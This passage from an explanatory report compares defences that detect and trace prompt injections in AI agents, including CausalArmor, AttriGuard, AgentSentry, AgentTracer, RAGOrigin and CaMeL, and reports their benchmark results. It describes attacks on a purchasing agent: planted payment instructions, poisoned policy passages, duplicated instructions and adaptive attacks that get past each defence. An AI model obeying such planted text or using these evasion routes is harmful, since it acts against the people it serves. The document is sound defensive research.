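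Reading every log would also defeat the purpose of having an agent. Suppose one run in 1,000 is compromised and a log takes ten minutes to read. A company would have to read for about 167 hours to find each compromised run. If it read only one log in 20, it would miss about 95% of the compromised runs.

A user who did open the log might still not recognise the problem. The competition's designers chose harmful actions that were related to the agent's task, and e-mail assistants mark messages as read all the time. Because the log doesn't record what the agent left out, the user would have to open the marked message, see that it mattered, and notice that the summary didn't mention it.

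A short list of what the agent changed, such as one message marked as read or one review posted with one star, would be more practical than a full log. The software that runs the tools would have to produce this list, because the model that writes the closing message may have followed the attacker's instructions. The list would reveal the missing deadline and the wrong review, but not a skewed choice of supplier.

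## Testing during a run whether outside content caused an action

So far the purchasing agent could only draft an order, which the manager could still cancel. Suppose the company also lets it pay deposits to suppliers. The manager asks only for a draft, but Birch's page includes an instruction for AI systems to pay a deposit at once, and the agent proposes a payment. Tracing the payment to that instruction afterward would not bring the money back, but the program that runs the agent's tools can hold the payment for a few seconds and first test whether the instruction caused it.

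The program copies the agent's context, changes or removes the outside content in the copy, and lets the model choose again. This is called counterfactual re-execution because it shows what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't occur. The program reads the call that the model proposes in the copy but never carries it out. If the model no longer proposes the payment when the page's text changes, the payment depended on that text. A detector, by contrast, including one that reads activations, looks for signs of an injection whether or not the agent acts on it.

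The MELON defence removes the user's request and treats a tool call as suspicious if the agent would still make it. Three newer methods differ in what they change and how they compare the results.

### CausalArmor

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare the influence of the user's request with the influence of each piece of outside text. The check runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending, writing or executing something, and the context contains untrusted text. Each tool result counts as one untrusted span. For the request and for every span, the program calculates a leave-one-out score, the drop in the proposed action's log-probability per token when that text is missing. It flags a span S if

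influence(S) > influence(request) − τ

With the default τ = 0, it flags any tool result that influences the action more than the user's request does. A higher τ flags more spans.

In an invented example, the agent proposes the deposit with probability 0.80 when it has all the content, 0.02 when Birch's page is removed, and 0.60 when only the manager's request is removed. The call names only the supplier because the payment system already has Birch's bank details. Leaving out the division by length, which is the same for both scores, the page's influence is ln(0.80/0.02) = 3.69 and the request's is ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.29. The page has far more influence than the request, so the program holds the payment.

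A second language model then removes instructions from the flagged text and keeps the facts relevant to the request. The program also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, and lets the agent choose its action again. Without this blanking, attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time on average instead of 0.29%, because the agent sometimes went back to a plan it had already written. In the published algorithm, the new action runs without another check.

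The scores come from a small open model, usually Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, because many providers don't reveal their models' probabilities. The small model scores the full context and all the reduced copies in one batch, so the check takes little time, although computation grows with the number of tool results. Like other scores from a stand-in model, these measure what influences the stand-in, which may differ from what influences the agent.

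Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk over a whole run:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T · M · e^(−(β + γ))

T is the number of steps and M is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when the untrusted text is removed, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours the right action over a malicious one. With 20 steps and five malicious actions, β + γ = 10 limits the risk to 0.45%, but β + γ = 4 gives a limit of 183%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. The proof also assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the cleaning worked, so it doesn't show that the cleaning works.

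### AttriGuard

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, sort tool calls into two categories. An intent-supported call is justified by the user's task and the history so far. An observation-driven call needed more influence from outside text than the task warrants. They define the control effect of the outside text on a call c as

CE(c) = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H⁰)

where H is the real context and H⁰ is an ideal version in which outside text still informs the agent but no longer steers it. Nobody can construct H⁰ exactly, and the probabilities are often unavailable, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison:

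1. The agent proposes a tool call from the real context.
2. A second language model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like structures into prose and commands into reports, so "You must pay a deposit now" might become "The page states that a deposit is due." A stricter setting also removes claimed reasons and prerequisites.
3. The agent chooses again from a copy of the context that contains the rewritten results. Its own past actions stay the same in the copy, so that the two runs don't drift apart for harmless reasons.
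4. The call goes ahead if the agent makes it again with the same arguments. If it uses the same tool with different arguments, a language model judges whether the original call fits the task. If it doesn't use that tool again, the program blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The real run continues with the original text. When He and colleagues had an agent on GPT-4.1-mini work from the rewritten text alone, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 54% of its tasks under attack, compared with 67% under the normal procedure. Using only the first rewrite, which removes code-like structures, let 12% of attacks succeed.

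### AgentSentry

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, test the agent each time a tool returns something, before its next action. They compare what the model does under four conditions:

| | Original tool result | Cleaned tool result |
|---|---|---|
| With the user's request | The action the agent proposes | Whether it still proposes that action |
| With an audit prompt instead | The action that the outside text is pushing for | Whether the push is gone |

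Under the audit prompt, the model copies out any words in the tool result that are meant to direct the agent and states the action they lead to. The program then makes the cleaned version by deleting only those words.

The published set-up runs each condition once, so the scores are simply 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues call the two main ones S^L and S^M:

S^L = 1 if the proposed action disappears when the program cleans the tool result

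S^M = 1 if the action found by the audit prompt disappears when the program cleans the tool result

The program raises an alarm if S^L and S^M are both 1. For the deposit, the agent would pay after reading the original page but only draft the order after reading the cleaned one, so S^L = 1. The audit prompt would lead the agent to pay with the original page but not with the cleaned one, so S^M = 1.

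Outside text can also take effect several steps later. The program therefore raises an alarm if the proposed action has outside effects and exactly matches one that the audit prompt brought out at any of the last three tool results. It also looks for a trend over three tool results. A third score, S^U, is 1 if the agent's proposed action disappears when the audit prompt replaces the user's request. The program fits straight lines through the values of S^U and S^M and calculates

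R = ½ · (downward slope of S^U + upward slope of S^M)

counting a slope in the other direction as zero. It raises an alarm if R is at least 0.25 and S^M was 1 at least once.

After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. The program then allows an action with outside effects only if the user's request, the trusted state or the remaining text supports the action's sensitive arguments. In AgentDojo's office workspace, the agent completed 92% of its tasks under attack when it continued this way, but only 55% when an alarm ended the run.

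The trend rule doesn't always test for a cause. In one run, a trip-planning agent read hotel reviews containing an instruction to recommend a particular hotel. Its next action was to look up more reviews. It would have done the same with the cleaned text, so S^L was 0. The values of S^M were 0, 0 and 1, a slope of ½, which gave R = 0.25, enough for an alarm. The final answer left out the planted recommendation, which an unprotected agent had included. The alarm was useful, but it went off because the audit prompt had detected an instruction, before any action depended on it.

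### Attack success, useful work and delay

All three groups tested their methods on AgentDojo with the attack that poses as an urgent message from the user:

| Method and agent model | Attacks that succeeded, without / with the method | Ordinary tasks completed, without / with the method | Time compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% / 0.6% | 53.6% / 56.3% | 1.3 times |
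| CausalArmor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% / 0.0% | 89.4% / 82.5% | 1.3 times |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% / 0.1% | 92.8% / 86.6% | 1.2 times |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% / 0.0% | 57.6% / 67.4% | 2.8 times |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% / 0.0% | 59.8% / 54.3% | 2.9 times |
| AgentSentry, GPT-4o | 33.2% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 76.3% | not reported |
| AgentSentry, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.3% / 0.0% | 72.2% / 75.3% | not reported |
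| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.4% / 0.0% | 85.6% / 80.4% | 2.2 times |

The times for AttriGuard come from runs under a different attack, and the other times come from ordinary tasks. There are fewer than 100 ordinary tasks, so a change of two or three points reflects only two or three tasks. CausalArmor's losses of six or seven points on the two stronger models are harder to dismiss, and they don't fit well with Kim and colleagues' claim that the method preserves useful work.

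The reported attack success rates of zero are also less certain than they look. AgentSentry stopped all 949 attempts against each model across three kinds of attack, but that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.39%. He et al. removed 62 of 944 attack cases because the user had handed control to outside content or the attack only changed the agent's text.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, AttriGuard reduced average attack success from 52% to 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 44% to 38% with Llama 3.3 70B. According to He and colleagues, this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it.

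Zhang and colleagues also ran the two rival methods and got much worse results than the methods' developers did. CausalArmor let through about 12–13% of attacks on average and intervened in 45–66% of ordinary tasks. AttriGuard let through 2–7% and intervened in 21–26%. The agent models and some of the attacks differed, which may explain part of the gap. But each group found its own method offered the best balance of security and useful work, so a comparison by researchers with no method of their own would be better evidence than any of these rankings.

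All three methods were worse at stopping longer attacks. Zhang and colleagues built 96 runs in which the attack unfolded over 3 to 24 pieces of content, sometimes through stored memory. The attack succeeded in 11 runs with AgentSentry, 37 with CausalArmor and 71 with AttriGuard. In half of the 96 runs, the attacker tried to make the agent collect more information than the user wanted and include it in a message to the right person. The final call looked normal, and AgentSentry detected this kind of attack mostly through the trend rule. With that rule switched off, the attack succeeded in 43 of 48 runs instead of 7.

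### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AttriGuard, the method from He and colleagues, underwent the hardest test. They gave an attacking model a description of the defence, told it which calls had been blocked, and let it try 200 times on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and six with Llama 3.3 70B. With Gemini, allowing 500 tries per case produced no more successes. Four successes in 61 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 16%. The same kind of attacker beat MELON in 82% of cases.

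Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent open a certain website. The attacking model had learned to drop the command and just mention that more information was available there. An agent looking for information might well open such a site anyway, so it still made the call after AttriGuard rewrote the content. Birch's page could do the same by mentioning that a partner site has the full price list.

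To test AgentSentry, Zhang and colleagues designed 36 variations on a few basic attacks, aimed at different parts of the method. Only 19 worked on an unprotected agent, and two of those got past AgentSentry. Both gave a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction for the audit prompt to remove. The test did not include the repeated search that He and colleagues used.

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, where an attacking model reads the conversation with a shop's agent and changes the product catalogue in response. CausalArmor reduced attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.6%, and took 1.4 times as long. Kim and colleagues don't describe the attacker as adapting to the defence, but they advise companies to keep their scoring model secret because an attacker could refine an attack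 against a copy of it.

For current agents, the adaptive results matter more than the table. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted almost 98% of the standard attack on its own, and GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all the instruction injections in Choi and colleagues' tests. A company using a newer model would accept the extra delay on every task mainly to stop attacks that these fixed tests don't contain.

### When an action should depend on outside content

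The price in an order has to come from the price tool, so an order that depends heavily on that tool's result is a sign that the agent is working as it should.

The invented deposit shows why this makes a decision rule hard to set. Compare the malicious page with an honest one that only states Birch's terms, when the manager has asked the agent to pay any deposit the supplier requires:

| | All content | Without the page | Without the request | Page's influence | Request's influence |
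|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page orders a payment, manager wants only a draft | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.69 | 0.29 |
| Page states the terms, manager wants any required deposit paid | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.69 | 3.00 |

The payment is proper in the second case, yet the page has the same influence as in the first. CausalArmor's default rule would flag both. A rule that required the page's influence to exceed the request's by at least 1 would separate them, but it would fail if the call had to include a ten-digit account number found only on the page. Without the page, the agent would have about one chance in ten billion of producing that number, so the page's influence would be at least ln(0.80 × 10^10) = 22.8, far more than that of any plausible request.

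Such a false alarm need not stop the payment. If the cleaning keeps the account number and the terms, the agent can propose the same payment again, and the company loses only some time. AttriGuard and AgentSentry also try to keep facts in place during the test itself and remove only the push to act, so an honest price or deposit should survive. However, a language model has to decide which words are facts and which are directions. He and colleagues present their method as an alternative to judging what outside text contains, but their rewriting and final check both still involve such judgements.

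The test is harder when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a file. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and do what it says. The notice raises the rent by 100, and an attacker has added a demand to send money to another account. The rent change and the transfer both depend on this file, so removing it would prevent both. In this case, the cleaning model separated them by removing the attacker's demand and keeping the new rent.

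He and colleagues exclude full delegation from their method's scope. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that a stranger can edit, the stranger can direct the agent by adding an item. They do include partial delegation, such as when a user asks the agent to e-mail Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page's language may determine which of them gets the e-mail, but an e-mail to Carol would require influence that the user never granted.

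The manager's request partly delegates the decision in this way, because it lets the suppliers' pages influence the choice between Alder and Birch. An order with a third company would stand out, but an order with Birch would probably pass all three tests, even if the long passage on Birch's page caused the agent to choose Birch. With AttriGuard, suppose the agent chose Alder after reading the rewritten pages. It would still be using the order tool, only with a different supplier, and the judging model would have to assess whether Birch was a reasonable choice, which it was.

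### Copies, old reasoning and false facts

Two copies of an instruction can hide each other's influence, as two documents approving the same supplier did under leave-one-out. If two tool results both tell the agent to pay the deposit, each has an influence of 0, which is below the request's 0.29, so CausalArmor lets the payment through. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several texts, but argue that one of them usually has to contain the decisive instruction. That argument is reasonable for an attack split into pieces, but it doesn't address one that repeats the whole instruction, which is also easier to write. Kim and colleagues suggest testing groups of texts together as future work.

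AttriGuard avoids this problem by rewriting all the tool results at once, but it leaves the agent's past actions unchanged, including any reasoning the agent wrote with them. If the agent noted two rounds ago that it would have to pay a deposit, that note is still in the copy and could lead the agent to pay there too. The payment would then seem to follow from the manager's task. This may be one reason AttriGuard did badly on the longer attacks, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test that explanation. AgentSentry has a similar gap, since attacker text can survive in parts of the context it doesn't clean.

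Repeated testing also creates more chances for a harmless mismatch. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B completed about 20% fewer ordinary travel tasks with AttriGuard than without it. They attribute this to small differences between the real run and the rerun. Some of these tasks need 18 tool calls. If each proper call had a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 30% of such runs would have at least one blocked by mistake.

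False facts are the most serious gap because these methods are designed to preserve facts. If Birch's page contained the forged price check that puts Alder at $990 per laptop, AttriGuard's rewriting would keep the figure, and the agent would choose Birch again. AgentSentry's audit prompt would find no instructions to the agent. CausalArmor might flag the page, but its cleaning model would probably keep a price that is relevant to the request. The agent would then place an order that otherwise suits the manager's goal but is based on a forged price.

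### What a failed test tells the manager

When the deposit does fail a test, the three methods would give the manager different amounts of information. AttriGuard could show that the deposit depended on outside text, but not which text, because it changes all of it at once. CausalArmor would identify Birch's page, but based on a different model from the one that made the choice. AgentSentry could usually show the exact words, which the manager could check against the page in a few seconds.

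This is better evidence about the cause than the agent's own account, and it establishes that the payment depended on the page. It doesn't establish that the dependence was improper, since the result could be the same if the manager had asked the agent to pay whatever deposit the supplier required. Telling the two cases apart requires checking what the manager asked for, but a request for "a supplier for 40 laptops" doesn't specify which decisions a supplier's website may influence.

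## Tracing an action back to its source after the run

Suppose the order with Birch went through, and a month later someone in purchasing points out that the company's policy prefers a two-year warranty, not three. Alder's cheaper laptops would have qualified. An investigator now has a log of the run and one action known to be wrong, and must find where the three-year figure entered the run and which later steps carried it to the order.

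In this run, the knowledge base returned a planted passage in the first round, and the agent repeated its figure, "three years", when it reasoned about the order and again in its closing message. An investigator who searched the log backwards and stopped at the first mention of that figure would blame the agent's own words. Longer logs contain many such repetitions, and the text that introduced a figure often looks much like the text that repeats it.

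### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Much of the work on this problem concerns failure attribution in systems where several agents share a task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) writes the log of a failed run as H = (h1, ..., hn), where each entry is one agent's output. The mistake step e is the earliest step whose error makes the run fail. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method's guess equals e. Agent accuracy is the share in which the guessed step belongs to the same agent as e, even if the step itself is wrong.

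The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), they came from two multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o. An algorithm assembled some of the teams of agents, and people built the others by hand. The 2025 tests asked GPT-4o to find the error by reading the whole log at once, by going through it one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained it. Liu and colleagues list those results beside their own, which come from small open models:

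| Method | Right agent, algorithm-built / hand-built | Exact step, algorithm-built / hand-built |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% / 12.0% | 19.1% / 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.1% / 53.4% | 13.5% / 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0% / 32.8% | 15.3% / 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, halving the log | 30.1% / 36.2% | 16.6% / 6.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 46.0% / 58.6% | 23.8% / 15.5% |

GPT-4o found the right agent about half the time when it read the whole log. But on the algorithm-built teams, all three of its methods identified the exact step less often than guessing would. Liu and colleagues did better, but their success rates correspond to only 30 of 126 runs and 9 of 58.

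Newer methods have improved on the 2025 results, but they still identify the agent responsible for a failure much more accurately than the exact step. This was true of every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Screening the steps directly with a language model found the exact step in 19% of the hand-built runs and 29% of the others.

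Part of the difficulty is deciding which of several errors caused the failure. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, avoids much of this by starting from successful runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inject one error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. This gave them 12,326 failed runs, labeled using the injected errors. Injected errors may still differ from those agents make on their own, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer. *DeFA* also counts guesses within one or three steps of the label, which is reasonable if a person will read that part of the log anyway.

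Some tests also give a method more help than an investigator would have. According to *Who Broke the System?* (2026), each record in Who&When includes the correct answer to the task, which makes an error easier to find. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the answer and removes data that would reveal where the benchmark's builders injected an error.

All of these benchmarks start with a failed run. The order with Birch would probably have passed as a success, because the agent completed it and followed the policy as it had read it.

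### Different questions about the same action

A3Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, covers actions whether or not the run failed. It contains 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy an action rested on, where a parameter came from, how an earlier failure spread to a later action, and what led to an unsafe action. For each question, the benchmark marks one source (the step where the basis for the action first took effect) and the later steps that carried it forward. The median history has about 23 steps, most of them irrelevant to the question, and the source is typically five steps before the action.

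The choice of Birch and the $37,600 total, for example, have different sources. To test whether this distinction matters, Liu and colleagues kept the run and the action fixed and changed only the question. They scored each ranking of steps by the position of the correct source, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Across 40 runs, the average was 0.67 with the right question, 0.51 with a vague one that asked for the source of the action, and 0.36 with a question about another aspect of the action. The rankings for that last question scored 0.70 against its own source, so a single list of "important" steps would have worked badly for at least one of these questions.

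Their method ranks the steps with small open models of two to three billion parameters, as follows:

1. A template turns the question into a choice between the recorded action and an alternative without the part in question. For the $37,600, the alternative would be to act without committing to that total.
2. A small model reads the log and both options. The program calculates how much the model's preference for the recorded action would shift if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. This quantity is a gradient, and one backward pass through the model gives it for every token.
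3. The program gives more weight to tokens that resemble the question.
4. It adds up the weighted values within each step.

The score of a step with n tokens is

score = (1/√n) · Σ g(i) · exp(R(i)/τ)

where g(i) is the size of the gradient at token i, R(i) is the token's similarity to the question, and τ sets how strongly that similarity counts. Dividing by √n keeps long steps from winning on length alone.

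Three small models each rank the steps. If they agree on the top step, the system accepts it as the source. Otherwise, a four-billion-parameter model chooses from the steps that any of the small models ranked in its top three. The procedure takes about seven seconds per question on one graphics processor, and each ranking needs far fewer passes through a model than leave-one-out.

The system named the right source for 64.5% of the 1,041 test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best frontier model in the comparison. Its lead is fragile. Reviewers had flagged 246 of the 1,396 questions because another source was plausible. Without the flagged questions, its lead narrowed to 70.4% against 67.9%, and if the four kinds of question count equally, Claude was slightly ahead, at 66.4% to 65.0%. Newer frontier models would probably do better.

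The averages hide large differences between kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example for the purchasing agent | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which rule favoured Birch? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a parameter | Where did the $37,600 come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Spread of a failure | Which failed search led to this second one? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | Which text led to the unrequested deposit? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

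Claude often chose a general statement of what the agent may do instead of the specific rule. The small models had trouble with parameters because they tended to pick a later mention of the value instead of the original one. In one run, a shop's agent found a customer's postcode in an old order, used it to change the address on another order, and then added it to the customer's account. When asked where the postcode came from, the system named the address change instead of the lookup. An investigator who used the better method for each kind of question would get about 73% right, but would need to know these results in advance to choose it.

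Agreement between the three small models is a useful but modest sign of reliability. They agreed on 38% of the questions and answered 77% of those correctly. When they disagreed, the system was right 57% of the time.

### A basis in the log may not be the cause

A source that this method finds in the log may not be what caused the model to act. In one set of Liu and colleagues' runs, the model that had acted, Qwen3.5-9B, was open, so they could use it to rank the sources of its own actions. Two Granite models, from a different family, were much less likely to choose the same actions, yet they ranked the sources better. If the rankings measured what had happened inside Qwen, Qwen should have had the advantage, so the rankings seem instead to reflect how well a model reads the log.

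That is enough to find where the $37,600 came from, because anyone can check the calculation, but not to establish why the agent preferred Birch. The policy passage gives a clear basis for that choice, so the method may well identify it as the reason even if the memory note or the long passage on Birch's page was decisive.

### Following an injection backwards

An injection can cause several actions that share no data. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. An instruction on the release page leads the agent to register an attacker's access key and, after a few legitimate steps, to clear its own working memory. An investigator who starts from the cleared memory needs to find the key, because the attacker can still use it. Tracing copied values wouldn't connect the two actions,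 since clearing the memory takes no input from the key.

AgentTracer uses the agent's stated intentions to trace a bad tool call back to its source. It starts from a call that someone has identified as bad and keeps only the part of the log between that call and the user request before it. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the user's request and the objects that tools returned or created, such as web pages and files. Each arrow represents a tool call and runs from the object that prompted it to the object it produced. A language model decides what prompted each call by reading the reasoning that the agent wrote beforehand, and the program keeps the link only if it matches a successful call in the log.

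Next, AgentTracer works out what the user authorised. It splits the request into tasks and adds the supporting steps each one normally needs, such as finding and reading a report before sending it. It takes these steps from a prepared knowledge base covering 11 classes of operation. It then marks a call as drift unless the call fits the action, target and any limits of at least one task, where limits include an amount or a required confirmation.

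Finally, AgentTracer follows the marked arrows backwards from the bad call. If the chain ends at outside content, it reports that content as the source of the injection. If the chain ends anywhere else, the agent may have misunderstood the request, and AgentTracer doesn't attribute the call to an injection.

Yao and colleagues tested this on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed into a history of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 tool calls. In 94.2% of cases on average, AgentTracer found the exact log line where the injection entered. It recovered 90.3% of the malicious calls, and 93.6% of the calls in its reconstructed chains were part of the attack. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found the entry point in 94, while the best rival method found 76 and the coding agent Codex, asked to investigate directly, found 70. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival methods from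 published descriptions, which may account for part of the gap.

These results depend on the reasoning records. When the researchers replaced the graph with one that linked the calls in chronological order, accuracy at finding the entry point fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of malicious calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. They take this to indicate how the method would perform on an agent that doesn't record its reasoning. Many companies would face this problem, because providers often withhold the full reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning could also mislead the method, because matching a link to a real call confirms that the call happened, but not that the agent made it for the reason it wrote down.

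On 100 runs without an attack, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5%) as drift. A manual review found another 25 links where the agent really had departed from the user's request with no attacker involved. Drift alone is therefore poor evidence of an attack, so it makes sense that the method also requires a chain leading to outside content.

Yao and colleagues also tried 45 cases in which an injection entered in one session and took effect in a later one. When a chain ends at a stored item, the method can look for the tool call that created it and continue from there in the earlier session. It found the entry point in more than 85% of the cases, or at least 39 of the 45. A result of 39 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 73% to 95%. Yao and colleagues excluded the test from their formal evaluation because it was too small and narrow. This approach could in principle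 trace the note about Birch back to the months-old web page. But if the memory system had saved the note by itself, the log might not contain a tool call that created it.

AgentTracer would not help with a skewed choice of supplier. The manager asked for an order with a suitable supplier, so a draft order with Birch fits the request and the method would have no drift to trace. It also doesn't cover attacks that never produce a tool call, such as EchoLeak.

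### From a wrong answer to a planted passage

Tracing a poisoned answer is a narrower task, because the false text must be somewhere in the knowledge base. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tracing method that needs only the question, the wrong answer, the knowledge base and the ability to query the models involved.

RAGOrigin first sets how far down the search results to look. It checks more than the passages the system retrieved, because a planted passage in sixth place would move up once someone deleted the ones above it. The method ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and divides it into groups of five, or however many passages the system normally retrieves. It gives each group in turn to the language model and stops once half of the groups tested do not produce the wrong answer. In the earlier example with three planted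 passages, the top five would produce the three-year figure. The next five, which include the staff questions and the minutes, would presumably produce two years, so the search would stop with ten candidates.

Each candidate then gets three scores: its similarity to the question according to the retriever, how well it helps a small language model predict the question, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts these on a common scale and averages them:

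responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

The genuine policy passage would score high on similarity and relevance but low on influence, because it gives the figure as two years. RAGOrigin uses a clustering algorithm to split the candidates into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and labels the high-scoring group as poisoned.

Across nine attacks and five question sets, the tracing method wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine passages it examined and missed almost none of the planted ones. With the flagged passages removed, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

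An earlier method, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge which passages caused the answer. It did nearly as well when the planted text promoted a specific false answer. But when attacks tried to make the system refuse to answer, RAGForensics missed 54–87% of the planted texts on two of the question sets. Zhang and colleagues explain that these texts contained instructions that also misled the judging model. After a clean-up based on RAGForensics, those attacks still succeeded 55–97% of the time across the five sets.

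RAGOrigin's clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group, so it could flag harmless passages as poisoned when the model had simply made a mistake. Someone therefore has to establish first that poisoning is the likely explanation. The method also can't distinguish a lie from an honest error in a document, though a company would want to correct either one.

Deleting a whole passage can remove too much. If someone changed one word in the genuine purchasing policy, the company would want to restore that word and keep the policy. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a method that traces an answer first to a passage and then to the span of characters responsible within it.

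### What each method requires

Chen and colleagues built TRACE to detect suspicious agreement between documents. Unusually, it runs before the model answers, so nobody has to doubt an answer first. In their tests, it caught 95–100% of poisoned sets, compared with 85–99% for RAGForensics, and was always faster. However, those figures come from a sensitive setting, while the reported false alarm rates below 10% come from a stricter one. TRACE also identified the answer the attacker wanted with around 90% accuracy on two question sets and at least 70% on the third.

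| Method | Records | Access to models | What someone must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure attribution on Who&When | Full log of the run | A capable language model | That the run failed |
| Liu and colleagues | Log of messages and tool calls | Small open models, including their gradients | Which action to examine, and what to ask about it |
| AgentTracer | Full log with the agent's reasoning | A capable language model | A bad tool call |
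| RAGOrigin | The question, the answer and the knowledge base | Queries to the answering model, plus a small open model | That the answer is wrong |
| TRACE | The question and the retrieved passages | Gradients from the answering model | Nothing in advance |

None of these methods suits every investigation. A company that runs its agent on a closed model could use RAGOrigin on its knowledge base or Liu and colleagues' method on its logs, but it couldn't run TRACE on that model itself. AgentTracer would work less well if the provider withheld the model's reasoning.

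### When nobody has noticed the harm

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems and defences against them, describes traceback as starting after a misleading or poisoned output "has been observed". This is a serious limitation because the most successful attacks give nobody a reason to look. AgentTracer's 94% is its accuracy when it is given the bad call. If the company notices only one bad call in ten, it will trace fewer than one in ten to an injection.

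Zhang and colleagues also assume that users report wrong answers honestly, but RAGOrigin looks for the passages behind whatever answer someone reports. If Birch's salesperson could report the true two-year figure as an error, the method might identify the genuine policy as poisoned.

Companies sometimes use a language model to review their agents' work, but that model may be shown too little of the run to catch mistakes. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated support desk by copying correct runs and inserting one fault into each copy. For four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, the reply to the customer stayed exactly the same. A model given only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults.

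When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Reviewing steps can therefore start an investigation even when no customer would have asked for one. But with only 100 correct runs, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, about 40% of alarms would be false. The faults also broke a written procedure that the model had been given, whereas an order based on a planted warranty figure breaks no rule that the agent has seen.

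A company could also trace a sample of actions that look normal. Each question takes seven seconds, so it could ask which policy each of last month's orders was based on, and have someone compare the passages with the approved documents. This might reveal the planted passage before anyone complained about a laptop. But A3Bench's policy questions are about rules written into the agent's instructions, so the 86% accuracy on them may not hold for policies the agent retrieves from a knowledge base.

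## What records and system design can guarantee

A company can limit what a source can influence without knowing what influenced the model. Companies already limit employees this way. If a new employee isn't allowed to sign contracts, a salesperson can't talk them into signing one.

### A plan written before the agent reads anything

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models, so that the one that plans never reads outside text. Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the purchasing agent, the steps would be:

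1. A planning model reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no documents or web pages. It writes a short program that fetches the policy, opens both suppliers' pages, gets both prices, compares the offers and drafts an order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables, and the planning model never sees the contents.
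3. When the task requires reading a text, the program passes it to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as the length of a warranty.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags, so a comparison that used Birch's page carries that page's tag.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call. One sample rule from Nikolaou and colleagues blocks a money transfer if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data.

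Suppose Birch's page tells AI systems to pay a deposit, and the quarantined model tries to obey. It still can't pay, because it has no tools and the program contains no payment step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model, where an injection can't add a call to a fixed plan. This holds for any wording of the attack, including untested ones, provided that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly.

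The drawback is that the planner can't react to what the agent finds. If the purchasing policy requires quotes from three suppliers, the planner can't account for this requirement, because it never reads the policy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit of the design, which can't handle a task whose steps are set out in untrusted data.

### Choosing between planned steps

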